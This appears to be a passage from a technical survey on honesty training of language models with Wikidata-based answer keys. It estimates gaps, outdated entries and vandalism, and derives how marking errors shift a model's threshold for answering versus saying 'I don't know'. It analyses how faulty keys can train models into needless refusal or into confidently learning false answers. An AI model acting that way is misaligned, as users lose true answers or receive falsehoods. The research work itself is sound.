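Scoring a text by the share of its claims that Wikipedia supports applies the closed-world default, because it counts unsupported claims the same as false ones. Suppose a model makes ten true claims and Wikipedia supports six of them. It scores 0.6, the same as if it had invented the other four. It could raise its score to 1 by leaving those four out, so the reward favours saying only what Wikipedia confirms.

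KnowRL scores the final answer separately, with +2 for a right answer, +1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. The team also removed questions with several possible answers, such as what Werner Heisenberg discovered, and questions about the present, such as who is in charge of Libya now. This should prevent many errors in marking final answers, but it doesn't help when the reasoning contains true claims that are missing from Wikipedia.

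In one test, the claim score seems to have made a model refuse less often. Ren, Qiao and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and tested it on 300 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. With a reward only for correct formatting, the model refused 24% of them. Adding the claim score reduced this to 17%. Adding the reward for final answers instead raised it to 37%, and adding both raised it to 41%. The extra refusals therefore came mainly from the points that the final-answer reward gives for refusing.

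The test provides little evidence about needless refusals because the model got fewer than 2% of the questions right before any of this training, which left very few it could refuse needlessly. Ren, Qiao and colleagues note that the true rate of false refusals is hard to establish because researchers can't easily tell exactly what a model knows.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, use three labels instead of two. They have a model answer each question eight times and split the answers into claims. A second model then labels each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information, based on a copy of Wikipedia from July 2025. The researchers use only the supported and refuted claims to train a scoring model to tell true claims from false ones.

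Undecided claims far outnumbered refuted ones. For a model with 14 billion parameters, the check found 551,849 supported claims, 26,392 refuted and 114,808 undecided. If the researchers had counted every unsupported claim as false, as KnowRL does, 81% of their "false" claims would have been claims Wikipedia didn't contradict. Some of those were surely made up, and nobody checked how many. But a scoring model trained on those labels would have learned partly to recognize what Wikipedia leaves out.

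The proportion of undecided claims was also 12% for a set of everyday questions that people had asked online, but 32% for questions written from Wikipedia articles. The higher figure is surprising because the claims were checked against Wikipedia. Perhaps answers to those questions contained more names, dates and other details, which are harder to find in ten retrieved passages.

Leaving out the undecided claims did not stop the model from becoming too cautious. Li, Wang and colleagues tested this on LongWiki, a set of questions requiring long answers, and measured how close each answer came to a target of 32 supported claims. The untrained model reached 66% of the target on average. After training with the new scoring model as the only factual reward, it reached 37%, although the share of its claims that were supported rose from 44% to 72%. With a more conventional reward, based on the share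 of claims that Wikipedia supports, it reached 53% of the target.

Their full method reached 68%, with 55% of claims supported. It adds a reward for covering a checklist of facts from the model's earlier answers that Wikipedia supports. This reward seems to have done more to keep the answers informative than the third label did. The results don't isolate the effect of the third label, because the researchers didn't train a version that differed only in counting undecided claims as false. They also measured accuracy as the share of claims with support, so an undecided claim that wasn't penalized in training could still lower the test score.

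### When absence is good evidence

Treating missing facts as false works well for some properties. Veseli and colleagues point out that a model's ability to name countries' capitals has little practical value for Wikidata, which already lists them. A country normally has one capital, so a model that names an unlisted city is almost certainly wrong. For South Africa, which has three, the key would need to include them all. Razniewski and colleagues give other examples where people keep complete records for practical reasons, such as a company's employees or the members of a major sports league. Galárraga and colleagues add that someone not recorded as the president of any country probably isn't one.

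Treating missing facts as false also saves time and money. Boylan and colleagues note that the open-world reading takes a lot of both, because people have to check the undecided cases. A trainer with hundreds of thousands of questions can't easily do that.

How far to trust a gap depends on the model as well as the database. Let π be the chance that the model's answer is true before anyone looks it up, and let r be the chance that Wikidata lists a true answer. If Wikidata lists no false ones, the chance that an unlisted answer is true is

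π(1 − r) / [π(1 − r) + (1 − π)].

If a model is right half the time and Wikidata lists 99% of the true answers, an unlisted answer from the model has only about a 1% chance of being true, so the trainer can reasonably mark it wrong. If Wikidata lists half of the true answers, as with Maria's children, the chance rises to 33%.

Now suppose the model is right 90% of the time. The chance that an unlisted answer is true becomes 8% for the nearly full record and 82% for the half-full one. With the half-full record, most answers the trainer marked wrong would be true. The same answer key therefore becomes less suitable as models improve.

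A trainer can partly predict where it is safe to treat a missing fact as false. Galárraga and colleagues used a program that learned rules from records people had checked. One rule was that if Wikidata gives a film's producer, the film's list of directors is probably complete. In tests on other records, when the program predicted that a list was complete, it was right every time for directors, 93% of the time for places of death, and only 38% of the time for spouses. The result for spouses was slightly worse than assuming that every record was complete.

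## How often are recorded facts wrong, out of date or vandalised?

Wikidata also contains false statements. These can do more damage to an answer key than gaps, because a trainer will usually mark the true answer wrong and the false one right.

There seems to be no reliable estimate of how many Wikidata statements are false. To get one, people would have to check a large sample by hand, which Marchesin, Ceccarello and Silvello (2026), in *LLMs as Stratification Signals for KG Accuracy Evaluation*, describe as too expensive to do often. When they used language models as checkers instead, their estimates of a database's accuracy were off by as much as 45%. The available evidence is one small audit of obscure facts, counts of statements that editors removed or flagged, and several audits of question sets.

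### An audit of obscure facts

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* gives the most detailed figures for individual properties. After a first round of testing, Bojie Li checked the hardest Wikidata questions against Wikipedia and primary sources. Li says the audit covered 557 questions from the three hardest levels, but the paper's breakdown of the test shows only 341 Wikidata questions in those levels and 557 across all seven.

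Li sorted the faults into five kinds. In the first, Wikidata itself was wrong. Some entries were out of date. Besides Roku's old address, Wikidata still placed the company Vista Outdoor in Clearfield after it had moved to Anoka. Other entries had the wrong sort of value. Wikidata listed the foundry Susse Frères as the creator of *L'Homme qui marche I*, a bronze by Alberto Giacometti. It recorded the Thai place Na Klang as named after Na Klang, though the name means "middle field". A few values were simply incorrect. Wikidata gave 2015 as the founding year of Makran Medical College, while Wikipedia gave 2017.

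The second kind of fault came from Li's own software, which sometimes copied the wrong date. For the George Eastman Museum, the key gave the building's date, 1905, although Wikidata correctly gave 1947 for the museum. The third and most common kind was an ambiguous name, such as "Putnam". The fourth was a political dispute. Wikidata lists Cape Plaka, in Crimea, as part of Ukraine, but a model might reasonably answer differently because Russia has occupied Crimea since 2014. The fifth was a question with several right answers. For example, the Cinémathèque de Tanger has three founders.

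Li made 119 changes to the test, rewording 64 questions, replacing 51 and correcting 4 answers. Elsewhere Li gives the number of corrected answers as five, but either figure is only about 1% of the audited questions. The share of false answers was probably higher, because Li replaced some faulty questions instead of correcting them. But Li made many of the replacements to add variety, because every Wikidata question in the two hardest levels had asked for a founding year.

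To find more varied questions, Li drew candidates from other Wikidata properties over several rounds and checked them on the web. Between 33% and 46% of these candidates failed this check, and the failure rate depended heavily on the property.

| Property | Passed the web check | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| River mouth | 100% | None found |
| Founding year | about 95% | Li's software chose the wrong date |
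| Film director | 67–100% | Films with the same title |
| Country of a cape, island, lake or mountain | 75–100% | Disputed territory |
| Founder | 75% | An organization instead of a person |
| Creator of a sculpture | about 70% | The foundry instead of the sculptor |
| Creator of a painting | about 70% | Nearly all had titles shared with other paintings |
| Screenwriter | 50% | The author of the story instead of the screenplay |
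| Headquarters | 25% | Old addresses |

These pass rates don't measure Wikidata's accuracy directly. Most of the failures for founding years were Li's copying errors, so Wikidata's error rate for that property was probably well below 5%. One clinic failed because its listed founder was the Order of the Holy Ghost, which may be correct but is an odd answer to "Who founded …?" The failures for headquarters are more serious, because companies had moved and nobody had updated their entries.

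The rates are also very uncertain. Li made about 120 manual checks for a test that ended up with 16 kinds of fact in its two hardest levels. If the checks were evenly spread, each kind got seven or eight. If two out of eight headquarters had passed, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from 3% to 65%. Even if all eight river mouths had passed, the interval would extend down to 63%.

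The audit also covered only obscure items, and the way Li chose them probably overstated Wikidata's error rate. Most of the questions checked came from the hardest level, where no reference model's answer had matched the key. A wrong key is one reason for a mismatch, so these questions will include an unusually large share of wrong keys. Suppose Wikidata lists addresses for 1,000 companies, and 100 of them are outdated. If a model knows the current address of 80% of the companies, it will match 720 of the 900 correct entries and none of the outdated ones. Of the 280 questions left over, 100, or 36%, will have a wrong key, although only 10% of all the addresses are outdated.

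An honesty trainer who collects the questions that a model "doesn't know" makes the same kind of selection, so the "I don't know" examples can have a much higher error rate than the database they came from.

### When the models were right and the key was wrong

The corrected questions are the most direct evidence of this problem. Li runs six reference models of increasing size on each question and sets its level by the smallest one that matches the key. All five corrected questions had been in the seventh and hardest level, meaning no model had matched the key. After the corrections they moved to the fifth level, which by Li's rule means that Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion parameters, had answered each of them correctly.

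With the original answer key, R-Tuning would have trained such a model to express doubt about facts it knew. The five questions show that this happens with real Wikidata entries and models, but they are far too few to estimate how often.

### Statements that editors removed or flagged

*A Study of the Quality of Wikidata* (Shenoy, Ilievski and colleagues, 2021) worked on a much larger scale, comparing 311 weekly copies of the database from October 2014 onwards. It looked for three signs of poor quality: statements that editors had removed for good, statements they had deprecated, and statements that broke Wikidata's own rules.

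One study found that editors removed 76.5 million statements from Wikidata over six years, equal to almost 7% of the 1.15 billion it had in December 2020. Many of the removed statements were true, so this isn't an error rate. About 28% of the removals involved duplicate items that editors had merged. When editors removed a date, they replaced it with the same date in a different format 61.5% of the time. They also replaced 14 million pieces of text, often for style, as when "Pamela C Rasmussen" became "Pamela C. Rasmussen". Some changes did correct errors, but those errors would affect only a trainer who used an older snapshot.

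Deprecated statements are a more immediate risk because they stay in the database, and a trainer who ignored ranks could copy them into an answer key. There were about 10 million, or 0.9% of the total. However, about 90% of them used five properties, mostly for measurements of stars and other objects in space, so few would appear in questions about people, companies or places.

Some Wikidata rules specify which kinds of things can have a property such as an occupation. Only 0.08% of the statements subject to a mandatory rule of this type broke it, compared with 0.76% for ordinary rules. Breaking a rule is a useful warning sign, since a third of the removed statements subject to a mandatory rule of this type had broken it.

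A statement can break one of Wikidata's rules without being false, because the rules can be out of date. The property "towards" was meant for transport stops, and all 64 statements that used it broke the rule. In 28 of them, editors had used it to give the direction of blood flow in a vein. A broken rule may also point to a missing statement instead of a false one. If Wikidata lists Anna as Karl's spouse but doesn't list Karl as Anna's, the second statement may be missing or the first may be false.

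A false value can satisfy every rule, which is the more important problem for an answer key. Los Gatos is a real town, so the rules allow it as a company's headquarters even after the company has left. They also allow 2015 as the founding date of a college that opened in 2017. The low rates of rule-breaking are therefore weak evidence that the kinds of error Li found are rare.

### Errors in finished question sets

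A trainer uses questions and answers rather than raw database statements, so audits of finished question sets come closer to measuring the errors in an answer key. *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets* reports a manual check of more than 1,000 questions from 16 sets built from knowledge graphs. On average, only 57% were correct.

Some answers were out of date. One set still gave Ollanta Humala as the answer to "Who is the president of Peru now?", although he left office in 2016. Some answers didn't fit the question, such as "2005" for where Andy Murray started playing tennis. Others were incomplete. One question asked for an American actress known for a film in which she also starred, and the key accepted only Lindsay Lohan.

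The 57% figure is a poor guide to Wikidata's accuracy. Many of the sets came from other databases, including Freebase, which has had no official release since 2016. The researchers also seem to have counted some badly written questions as incorrect. Among the sets that used Wikidata at least in part, correctness ranged from 38% to 67%, but the researchers usually checked only 60 questions from each. For a set with 65% correct, that gives a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Many of the sets also contain questions that combine several facts, which leaves more room for mistakes. FreebaseQA, a set of simple trivia-style questions, was almost 99% correct.

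The same researchers then built their own set from recent Wikidata data, using a language model to write the questions and a database query to confirm each answer. They checked 300 examples by hand and found that 96% were accurate. They were assessing their own dataset, and they started from subjects that Wikipedia's editors consider especially important, so accuracy might be lower for obscure subjects. Still, the result suggests that most of the errors in the older sets came from their age and construction, not from a high rate of false statements in Wikidata.

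In *DRBENCHER*, Lee, Fernandez Astudillo and Florian (2026) generated 354 questions that require a model to identify something from clues, look up its properties and do a calculation. Experts judged 76% of them valid. Of the 86 faulty questions, 30 had outdated or incorrect data, 24 had ambiguous descriptions, 19 contained details a language model made up while writing the question, and the other 13 confused one thing with another.

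Bad data affected 8.5% of all questions, but 22 of the 30 cases were in finance, where the figures came from company filings that change every quarter. In geography and history, which seem to have relied mainly on Wikidata, bad data affected only 5 of 149 questions, or about 3%. The experts often disagreed about whether a question was valid, so Lee and colleagues had one person make the final decisions. Outdated data caused only about a tenth of the disagreements, so these counts are more reliable than the counts of ambiguous questions.

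Ma, Rayeed and colleagues (2026) compared Wikidata's values with Wikipedia's text in *Identifying and Resolving Pitfalls of Knowledge-Based VQA Benchmarks*. They used a language model to check InfoSeek, a set of questions about pictures. InfoSeek's answers come from Wikidata, but models are meant to find them in Wikipedia articles. By this check, the articles didn't support about 22% of the answers, compared with about 1% for E-VQA, a similar set that takes its answers from Wikipedia itself.

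An unsupported answer may still be correct. InfoSeek gives the elevation of the Wright Brothers National Memorial as 10 feet, but the supplied article doesn't mention the elevation. For the mass of a McLaren car, InfoSeek gives 1,302 kg and Wikipedia gives 1,301 kg. Ma and colleagues don't report how many of the 22% were wrong, but they found that 47% of InfoSeek's questions were ambiguous, often because the wording left out a place, a date or the quantity to measure. This again suggests that turning statements into questions creates many of the errors in an answer key.

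### Vandalism

Vandalism is deliberate damage, such as a joke, an insult or a false claim. In 2017, someone changed Wikidata's entry for Bulgaria, and iPhones began answering questions about the country's national anthem with "Despacito", a pop song. *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to show how quickly an error in Wikidata can spread to other products. If a trainer had copied the damaged entry into an answer key, a model that named the real anthem, "Mila Rodino", would have been marked wrong.

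Wikidata receives about ten edits a second, too many for volunteers to check one by one. Since 2016, they have used ORES, a program that estimates whether an edit is vandalism. ORES relies mostly on information about the editor and the edit, and on a few simple signs, such as a change to someone's gender or date of birth.

Trokhymovych and colleagues built a replacement that relies more on what an edit changes. It first turns each change into a short text, so that a new value for Bulgaria's anthem appears as words instead of item numbers. A language model trained on about 100 languages then scores the text. A second program combines this score with other information, such as the age of the editor's account, to estimate the chance that someone will undo the edit.

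In the main test, volunteers using the new detector would have to review 29% of edits to catch 99% of the vandalism, compared with 55% using ORES. In a smaller test, an experienced editor judged 755 edits. Given one edit the editor would undo and one the editor would keep, the new detector gave the bad edit a higher score 93% of the time, compared with 88–89% for ORES. The new detector also treated anonymous and new editors somewhat more fairly, which matters because people may stop contributing if others wrongly undo their work.

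However, the new detector may be worse at catching the vandalism most likely to end up in an answer key. It learned mainly from edits that other people had undone. If nobody noticed a subtle false date, the edit would have appeared in the training data as a good one. The detector also didn't cover changes to ranks or to the dates attached to a statement. A vandal could rank an old address above the current one, and a trainer who relied on ranks would copy the old address.

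The study doesn't estimate how common vandalism is. Undone edits made up about 8% of the training data, but the researchers had left out many good edits to make the bad ones less rare, so the true share must be lower. They kept all the undone edits made by hand through Wikidata's website, except those undone by the person who made them or involved in a dispute. This left about 370,000 undone edits over two years, or roughly 500 a day.

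That is only a rough guide to the amount of vandalism. Some of the 500 edits were honest mistakes, and some changed only a name or description. But one edit can damage several statements, and the count leaves out vandalism that nobody had noticed.

### How much vandalism ends up in a snapshot?

A snapshot contains only the damage that nobody has repaired by the time it is taken. If the rate of vandalism is fairly steady, the expected amount is

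damaged statements in the snapshot ≈ new damage per day × average days before repair.

Suppose vandals damage 100 statements a day. Editors repair 90 of them within an hour, but the other 10 last 200 days. The average survival time is about 20 days, so a snapshot of the database will contain about 2,000 damaged statements. All but about four of them will be from the group that lasts 200 days.

In this example, half of the damage is gone within an hour. A trainer who used that median lifetime instead of the average would expect about 4 damaged statements in the snapshot rather than 2,000.

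Vandalism on Wikipedia seems to follow a similar pattern. The Signpost (2009), a newspaper written by Wikipedia's editors, estimated that volunteers undid half of the vandalism on English Wikipedia within four minutes, but that about 10% lasted for months or years. These figures are old and don't cover Wikidata. On Wikimedia Phabricator, Wikimedia's developers have charted repair times for Wikidata, apparently using a geometric mean. Like the median, a geometric mean gives little weight to the few repairs that take very long, so it can't replace the ordinary average in the calculation.

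Trokhymovych and colleagues report that vandalism of names and descriptions lasts more than twice as long in other languages as in English, though they don't give an average survival time in days. Trainers may use these names and descriptions as accepted spellings of an answer, so a key for questions in a less common language could contain more vandalism than an English one.

A rough estimate of the damage is possible even without a measured survival time. At 500 damaged statements a day, an average survival time of 30 days would leave 15,000 in a snapshot, or one in 80,000 of about 1.2 billion statements. If the damage lasted a year on average, the share would be about one in 6,600, or 0.015%. Even with ten times as much vandalism and an average survival time of two years, it would be only 0.3%.

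The share of vandalised facts could be higher in a particular question set, because vandals don't choose their targets at random. Editors undo changes to entries about people 46% more often than changes to other entries, and trainers often ask about people. But this difference is much too small to make vandalism a leading source of error.

### Why outdated values are more common

Volunteers and detection programs check a list of edits to Wikidata, including those made by vandals. This list doesn't show when an entry has gone out of date. If a company moves, for example, an entry that was correct when someone added it becomes false without being edited.

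Wikipedia's citations of retracted papers show how long this kind of error can last. Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds* reports on a study of 1,181 such citations, just over half of which were added before the retraction. Editors corrected many of these quickly, but the median time to correction was 3.68 years. These figures are for Wikipedia rather than Wikidata, and a retraction is different from a change of address, but in either case someone has to notice the change before the record can be corrected.

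The snapshot calculation also works for outdated values. Suppose a database lists 10,000 companies, 5% of them move each year, and editors take four years on average to update an address. About 500 × 4 = 2,000 addresses, or 20%, will be outdated at any time. With 5% of companies moving each year, delays would have to be far longer to reach the 75% that Li found for obscure companies, which is another reason to doubt that Li's small sample is typical. But even if only 1% of headquarters were out of date, that would be more than 60 times the share of vandalised statements in a snapshot, assuming vandalism lasts a year on average.

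Gaps can be even more common. The 2015 estimate was that only 15% of lists of children were complete. Even if that figure is far off, vandalism is very unlikely to affect nearly as many families.

For most question sets, vandalism is probably a much smaller problem than gaps or outdated values. Gaps are likely to cause most of the errors for properties with several values, such as a person's children, while outdated values are the main risk for headquarters and officeholders. Birthplaces and river mouths normally have one value that doesn't change, so ordinary mistakes and badly written questions are a bigger concern for them than gaps or outdated values.

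## How does a faulty answer key change when a model should answer?

Gaps, old addresses and careless templates lead the trainer to mark some true answers wrong or some false answers right. Both errors change how sure a model must be before answering earns more reward than saying "I don't know". The size of the change can be derived with a little algebra, but nobody seems to have published an experiment that trains a model for honesty on a Wikidata key and varies the key's errors.

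### The answering threshold

Let p be the chance that a model's answer is true, α the rate of false rejection and β the rate of false acceptance. The answer can earn a right mark in two ways. It can be true and escape false rejection, which has probability (1 − α)p, or it can be false and benefit from false acceptance, which has probability β(1 − p). Adding the two gives q, the chance of a right mark:

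q = β + (1 − α − β)p.

Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, derive the same equation for any set of binary labels in which errors have flipped some of the labels. With a perfect key, q equals p, but when the key has errors, the model's reward depends on q while the user cares about p.

Say a right mark earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong mark loses c points. Answering then earns q − c(1 − q) on average, which is above zero when q is greater than

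t = c/(1 + c).

Kalai and colleagues propose stating this threshold, t, in a test's instructions and setting the penalty at t/(1 − t). For a threshold of 75%, their paper lists a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.

Putting the two equations together shows how likely an answer must be to be true. As long as α + β is below 1, answering pays when

p > (t − β)/(1 − α − β).

With c = 3 and a perfect key, the model should answer when it is more than 75% likely to be right. If the trainer wrongly rejects 10% of true answers and never accepts a false one, the threshold rises to 0.75/0.9, or 83%. If it wrongly rejects 20%, the threshold is 94%. At 25%, an answer that is certainly true earns an average of 0.75 − 3 × 0.25 = 0, the same as abstaining, so the model gains nothing by answering any question.

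Harsher penalties leave less room for error. The table gives the threshold for three penalties when β is zero.

| False rejection (α) | c = 1 | c = 3 | c = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| 5% | 53% | 79% | 95% |
| 10% | 56% | 83% | 100% |
| 20% | 63% | 94% | never pays |
| 25% | 67% | 100% | never pays |
| 50% | 100% | never pays | never pays |

Once the false-rejection rate α reaches 1/(1 + c), where c is the penalty for a wrong answer, a model no longer gains expected reward by answering, even when it is certain of the answer. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) trains models with penalties of up to 20 points, and at 20 points a false-rejection rate of just under 5% is enough to reach this threshold. A trainer who uses a high penalty to make a model very careful therefore needs a key that rejects very few correct answers.

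A higher threshold reduces false answers, which can make the damage hard to notice. Suppose a model faces 300 questions and is 95% likely to be right on 100 of them, 80% on another 100 and 60% on the rest. With c = 3 and a perfect key, it should answer the first 200, getting 175 right and 25 wrong. With 10% false rejection, it should answer only the first 100, getting 95 right and 5 wrong. Its accuracy when it answers rises from 87.5% to 95%, and it says "I don't know" more often, so it may look more honest. But it gives up 80 true answers to avoid 20 false ones, which is a net loss even when a false answer is penalized three times as much as a true one is rewarded.

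False acceptance has the opposite effect. With c = 3, β = 0.1 and α = 0, the threshold falls to 0.65/0.9, or about 72%. An answer with a 73% chance of being true would lose 0.08 points on average under a perfect key but gains about 0.03 under this one, so guessing becomes worthwhile.

For most questions built from a database, the false rejection rate is probably higher than the false acceptance rate. If a tenth of the entries for headquarters are wrong, the trainer will reject the true answer to about a tenth of the questions. But it will accept a false answer only if that answer names the same wrong town as the key, which is unlikely when there are thousands of towns to choose from. On yes-or-no questions, however, a wrong key always makes the trainer accept the one false answer. If a tenth of the entries were wrong, both rates would be 10%, and with c = 3 the threshold would rise to 81%.

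Menon and colleagues show that when the two error rates are equal, one half is the only threshold that does not change. TruthRL's one-point penalty sets the threshold at one half, so a moderately faulty key should not move it on yes-or-no questions. R-Tuning has no penalty, but a similar calculation applies. If the label "I am sure" appears with probability q and the model learns to give whichever label is more common, it will say it is sure when q is above one half. On open questions with 10% false rejection, q passes one half when p, the chance that the model's answer is correct, is above 56%.

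This assumes that the errors are random, so that the chance of a marking error depends only on whether the answer is true. It also assumes that the model can estimate its own chance of being right, and that training leads it to give whichever reply earns more on average. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) derives the threshold for a perfect key and describes similar assumptions about the model as idealised.

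### Why abstention is more sensitive than the choice of answer

Random errors do much less harm when a model only has to choose between answers. Take a model that gives one town an 80% chance of being a company's headquarters and another town 15%. With 20% false rejection and no false acceptance, those answers have a 64% and a 12% chance of a right mark. The first town is still the better answer. For any two answers,

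q₁ − q₂ = (1 − α − β)(p₁ − p₂).

The β at the start of each q cancels out, leaving a smaller gap in the same direction. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, proves a closely related result that goes back to 1988. If errors flip each label at the same rate, and that rate is below one half, the rule that does best on the faulty labels also does best on the true ones.

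Research on reinforcement learning with faulty marking has built on the same fact. In the analysis in *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026), the outcome depends on the sign of 1 − α − β. If it is positive, the model moves towards right answers, but more slowly than with perfect marking. If it is zero, the model drifts, and if it is negative, wrong answers take over. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, explains that β drops out because the usual algorithm scores each answer against the average of the other answers to the same question.

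That analysis leaves out the option of saying "I don't know". An abstention earns zero whatever the key contains, so its score contains no β to cancel the one in an answer's score. With c = 3, the town with an 80% chance of being right should earn 0.2 points on average, but with 20% false rejection it loses 0.44. The town is still the model's best answer, but abstaining now scores higher. Reassuring results about noisy rewards in mathematics or programming, where the model must always answer, are therefore little evidence that honesty training can tolerate the same noise.

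The fixed reward causes the trouble. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) considers a system that abstains on a chosen share of questions, those with the lowest scores, instead of comparing each score with a fixed number. Only the order of the scores then matters, so squaring them all or taking their square roots left the system's accuracy unchanged. Random marking errors also preserve the order if their rates are the same for every question, so a model that always declined the fifth of questions it was least certain about would decline the same ones as before. But someone still has to choose the share, and a trainer who chose it by counting the answers marked right would let the key's errors affect that choice.

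Adapting the reward to each question can make a faulty key more harmful. *TIAR* (2026) criticises TruthRL's fixed threshold of one half and instead adjusts the reward for abstaining to the model's record on the question. Abstaining loses a point if every attempt is marked correct and earns a point if every attempt is marked wrong. This is sensible when the key is right, but if the key lists a company's old address, a model that always gives the new one is marked wrong every time. Abstaining would then score two points more than the true answer, compared with one point more under TruthRL.

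### How closely does training follow the threshold?

Training doesn't always lead a model to the threshold it should use. TruthRL and many similar methods use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several replies to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The standard version also divides each reply's difference from that average by the spread of scores in the group.

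He and colleagues show that this division can remove the effect of the penalty. In a group with six abstentions and two wrong answers, each wrong answer scores −1.73 whether the penalty is one point or nine. The size of the penalty matters only in groups that contain all three of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, which were rare in their training runs.

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses a model that has become so cautious that a group seldom contains more than one answer. A right answer then raises the model's tendency to answer by as much as a wrong one lowers it, so the balance point is q = one half, whatever penalty the trainer chose. A simplified model that sets its answering rate separately for each question never answers when q is below one half and always answers when q is above the intended threshold. In between, it answers only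 occasionally, at a rate that depends on the size of the group.

A small error in the key can move a question from one level to another. With c = 3, the threshold is 75%, so the model would always answer a question when its answer is 80% likely to be true. If the key wrongly rejects 10% of true answers, q for that answer falls to 72%, and the model would answer the question only now and then.

Removing the division restores the effect of the penalty, but the model's behavior still matches the formula only loosely. He and colleagues trained a model this way to follow a confidence target given in the prompt. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy when it did answer rose from about 68% to 81%, still well short of the 90% target. The formula is therefore better at predicting the direction in which an error in the key will shift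 a model's behavior than at predicting where that behavior will settle.

One run in *Honesty Is a Race*, a study of a small model on grade-school arithmetic, suggests that a modest error in the answer key could sometimes matter a great deal. The penalty for a wrong answer was 1.25 times the break-even value, which put the accuracy threshold for answering at about 75%. The model was right only 70% of the time at the start, so it should have learned to abstain. But its arithmetic improved, and within 40 training steps its accuracy on the problems it answered had passed 75%. At the end of training, it still answered 94% of the test problems.

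The answer key in that experiment was sound. If the trainer had wrongly rejected 10% of true answers, the model would have needed an accuracy of 83% to justify answering. In two other runs, where it answered nearly everything, its accuracy reached only about 79% in the first 60 steps. It might well have stopped answering before it reached 83%, and once a model stops answering, it has no right answers to learn from.

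### Different error rates for different properties

Some properties in Wikidata are much less reliable than others, so a single α for the whole key is a simplification. Menon and colleagues' equation allows the error rates to vary from question to question, which means that each property has its own threshold. Here are three made-up cases with c = 3 and β = 0:

| Property | False rejection (α) | Answering pays above |
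|---|---|---|
| Birthplace | 2% | 77% |
| Employer | 15% | 88% |
| Children | 50% | never |

The figure for children comes from the example of Maria Keller, where Wikidata listed half of her children. A model can usually tell from the wording which property a question is about, so it will probably learn to answer freely about birthplaces, to be cautious about employers and never to name anyone's children, even when it knows their names well. Someone using the model would probably conclude that it had learned little about families.

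A model that couldn't tell properties apart would fare worse. If half of its training questions were about birthplaces, with no errors, and half were about children, with 50% false rejection, the average false rejection rate would be 25%. With c = 3, the model would gain nothing by answering either kind. A model that recognised the property would have this problem only with the questions about children.

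Differences in error rates between properties also change the ranking of answers, which random errors preserve. With the rates in the table, a child's name that is 95% likely to be true has only a 47.5% chance of being marked right, while a birthplace that is 60% likely to be true has a chance of about 59%. A model that declined the questions with the lowest chance of a right mark would therefore decline to name the child before it declined to give the birthplace. Menon and colleagues prove that the ranking survives some kinds of uneven error, but the errors have to be most common where the truth itself is most uncertain, and gaps in a list of children are unrelated to the model's uncertainty.

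The option to abstain makes a badly recorded property more harmful in another way. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) points out that if a checker marks every answer in some domain wrong, a model can learn nothing useful there, because all its answers score the same. But in honesty training, an abstention scores zero and an answer marked wrong loses c, so once the model tries saying "I don't know", training reinforces that response.

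It is less certain whether models learn a separate threshold for each property. *Honesty Is a Race* also trained models to judge whether programs contained bugs, and measured how far training on one kind of program changed the verdicts on the other. For one model, an update based on correct programs moved its verdicts on buggy programs 0.89 times as far as an update based on buggy programs did. At that stage of training, the model was mostly shifting a general tendency to say "buggy". When the researchers then left the correct programs out of training, the share of them that the model called correct fell from 80% to zero within 30 steps.

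Saying "I don't know" could spread in the same way. If so, a model that lost points for naming people's children would also become more hesitant about birthplaces, at least until enough correctly graded answers about birthplaces reversed the effect. This is only a possibility, because judging programs is a different task from recalling facts, but a trainer can't assume that a bad property will affect only questions about that property.

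### When the model and the key share a mistake

False acceptance is rare on open questions as long as the model's mistakes are unrelated to the key's. But an address that is out of date in a model's training text may well be out of date in Wikidata too. If the model and the key both still place Roku in Los Gatos, then with c = 3 the model gets a point for "Los Gatos", nothing for "I don't know" and −3 for the correct answer, "San Jose". No level of caution helps, because the model is confident in the old address and would score one point less by abstaining.

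For this one question, the true answer always fails and the false one always passes, so α and β are both 1 and the factor 1 − α − β is −1. The better the model follows the reward, the more firmly it will learn the false answer. The closest evidence comes from Gupta and Joshi, who report that training a model on wrong answers taken from its own mistakes steadily lowered its accuracy in mathematics.

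Shared mistakes also mean that α and β depend on both the key and the model. Suppose a key lists the addresses of 1,000 companies, and 100 of the addresses are out of date because the companies have moved. Two models both give the current address for 830 of the 900 companies with correct entries and a wrong one for the other 70. They differ only on the 100 companies that have moved.

| | Model that learned from older text | Model that learned from newer text |
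|---|---|---|
| Gives the same old address as the key | 80 | 20 |
| Gives the new address | 20 | 80 |
| Answers that are true | 850 | 910 |
| Answers the trainer marks right | 910 | 850 |
| False rejection (α) | 2% | 9% |
| False acceptance (β) | 53% | 22% |

The model with newer knowledge gives 60 more true answers but is marked right 60 fewer times. Error rates that a trainer measured with one model would be badly wrong for the other, even though the key hadn't changed.

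The threshold formula also fails here, because it assumes the trainer accepts half of the older model's false answers at random. In fact, the trainer accepts every old address that matches the key and rejects any other wrong town. With c = 3, the older model's rates give a threshold of 49%, which would have it answer whenever it was about half sure. It would do best by answering confidently wherever it remembered what old sources recorded and staying cautious about everything else.

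### Stated confidence

A faulty key also distorts the confidence that a model learns to state. Damani and colleagues' reward is highest when the stated confidence equals q, the chance that the answer matches the key, rather than p, the chance that it is true. Suppose the trainer wrongly rejects 10% of true answers. If an answer is 95% likely to be true, the best confidence to state is 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5%, and even if it is certainly true, the best is 90%. If the trainer also accepts 10% of false answers, the best stated confidence always lies between 10% and 90%. It is 14% for an answer with a 5% chance of being true and 86% for one with a 95% chance.

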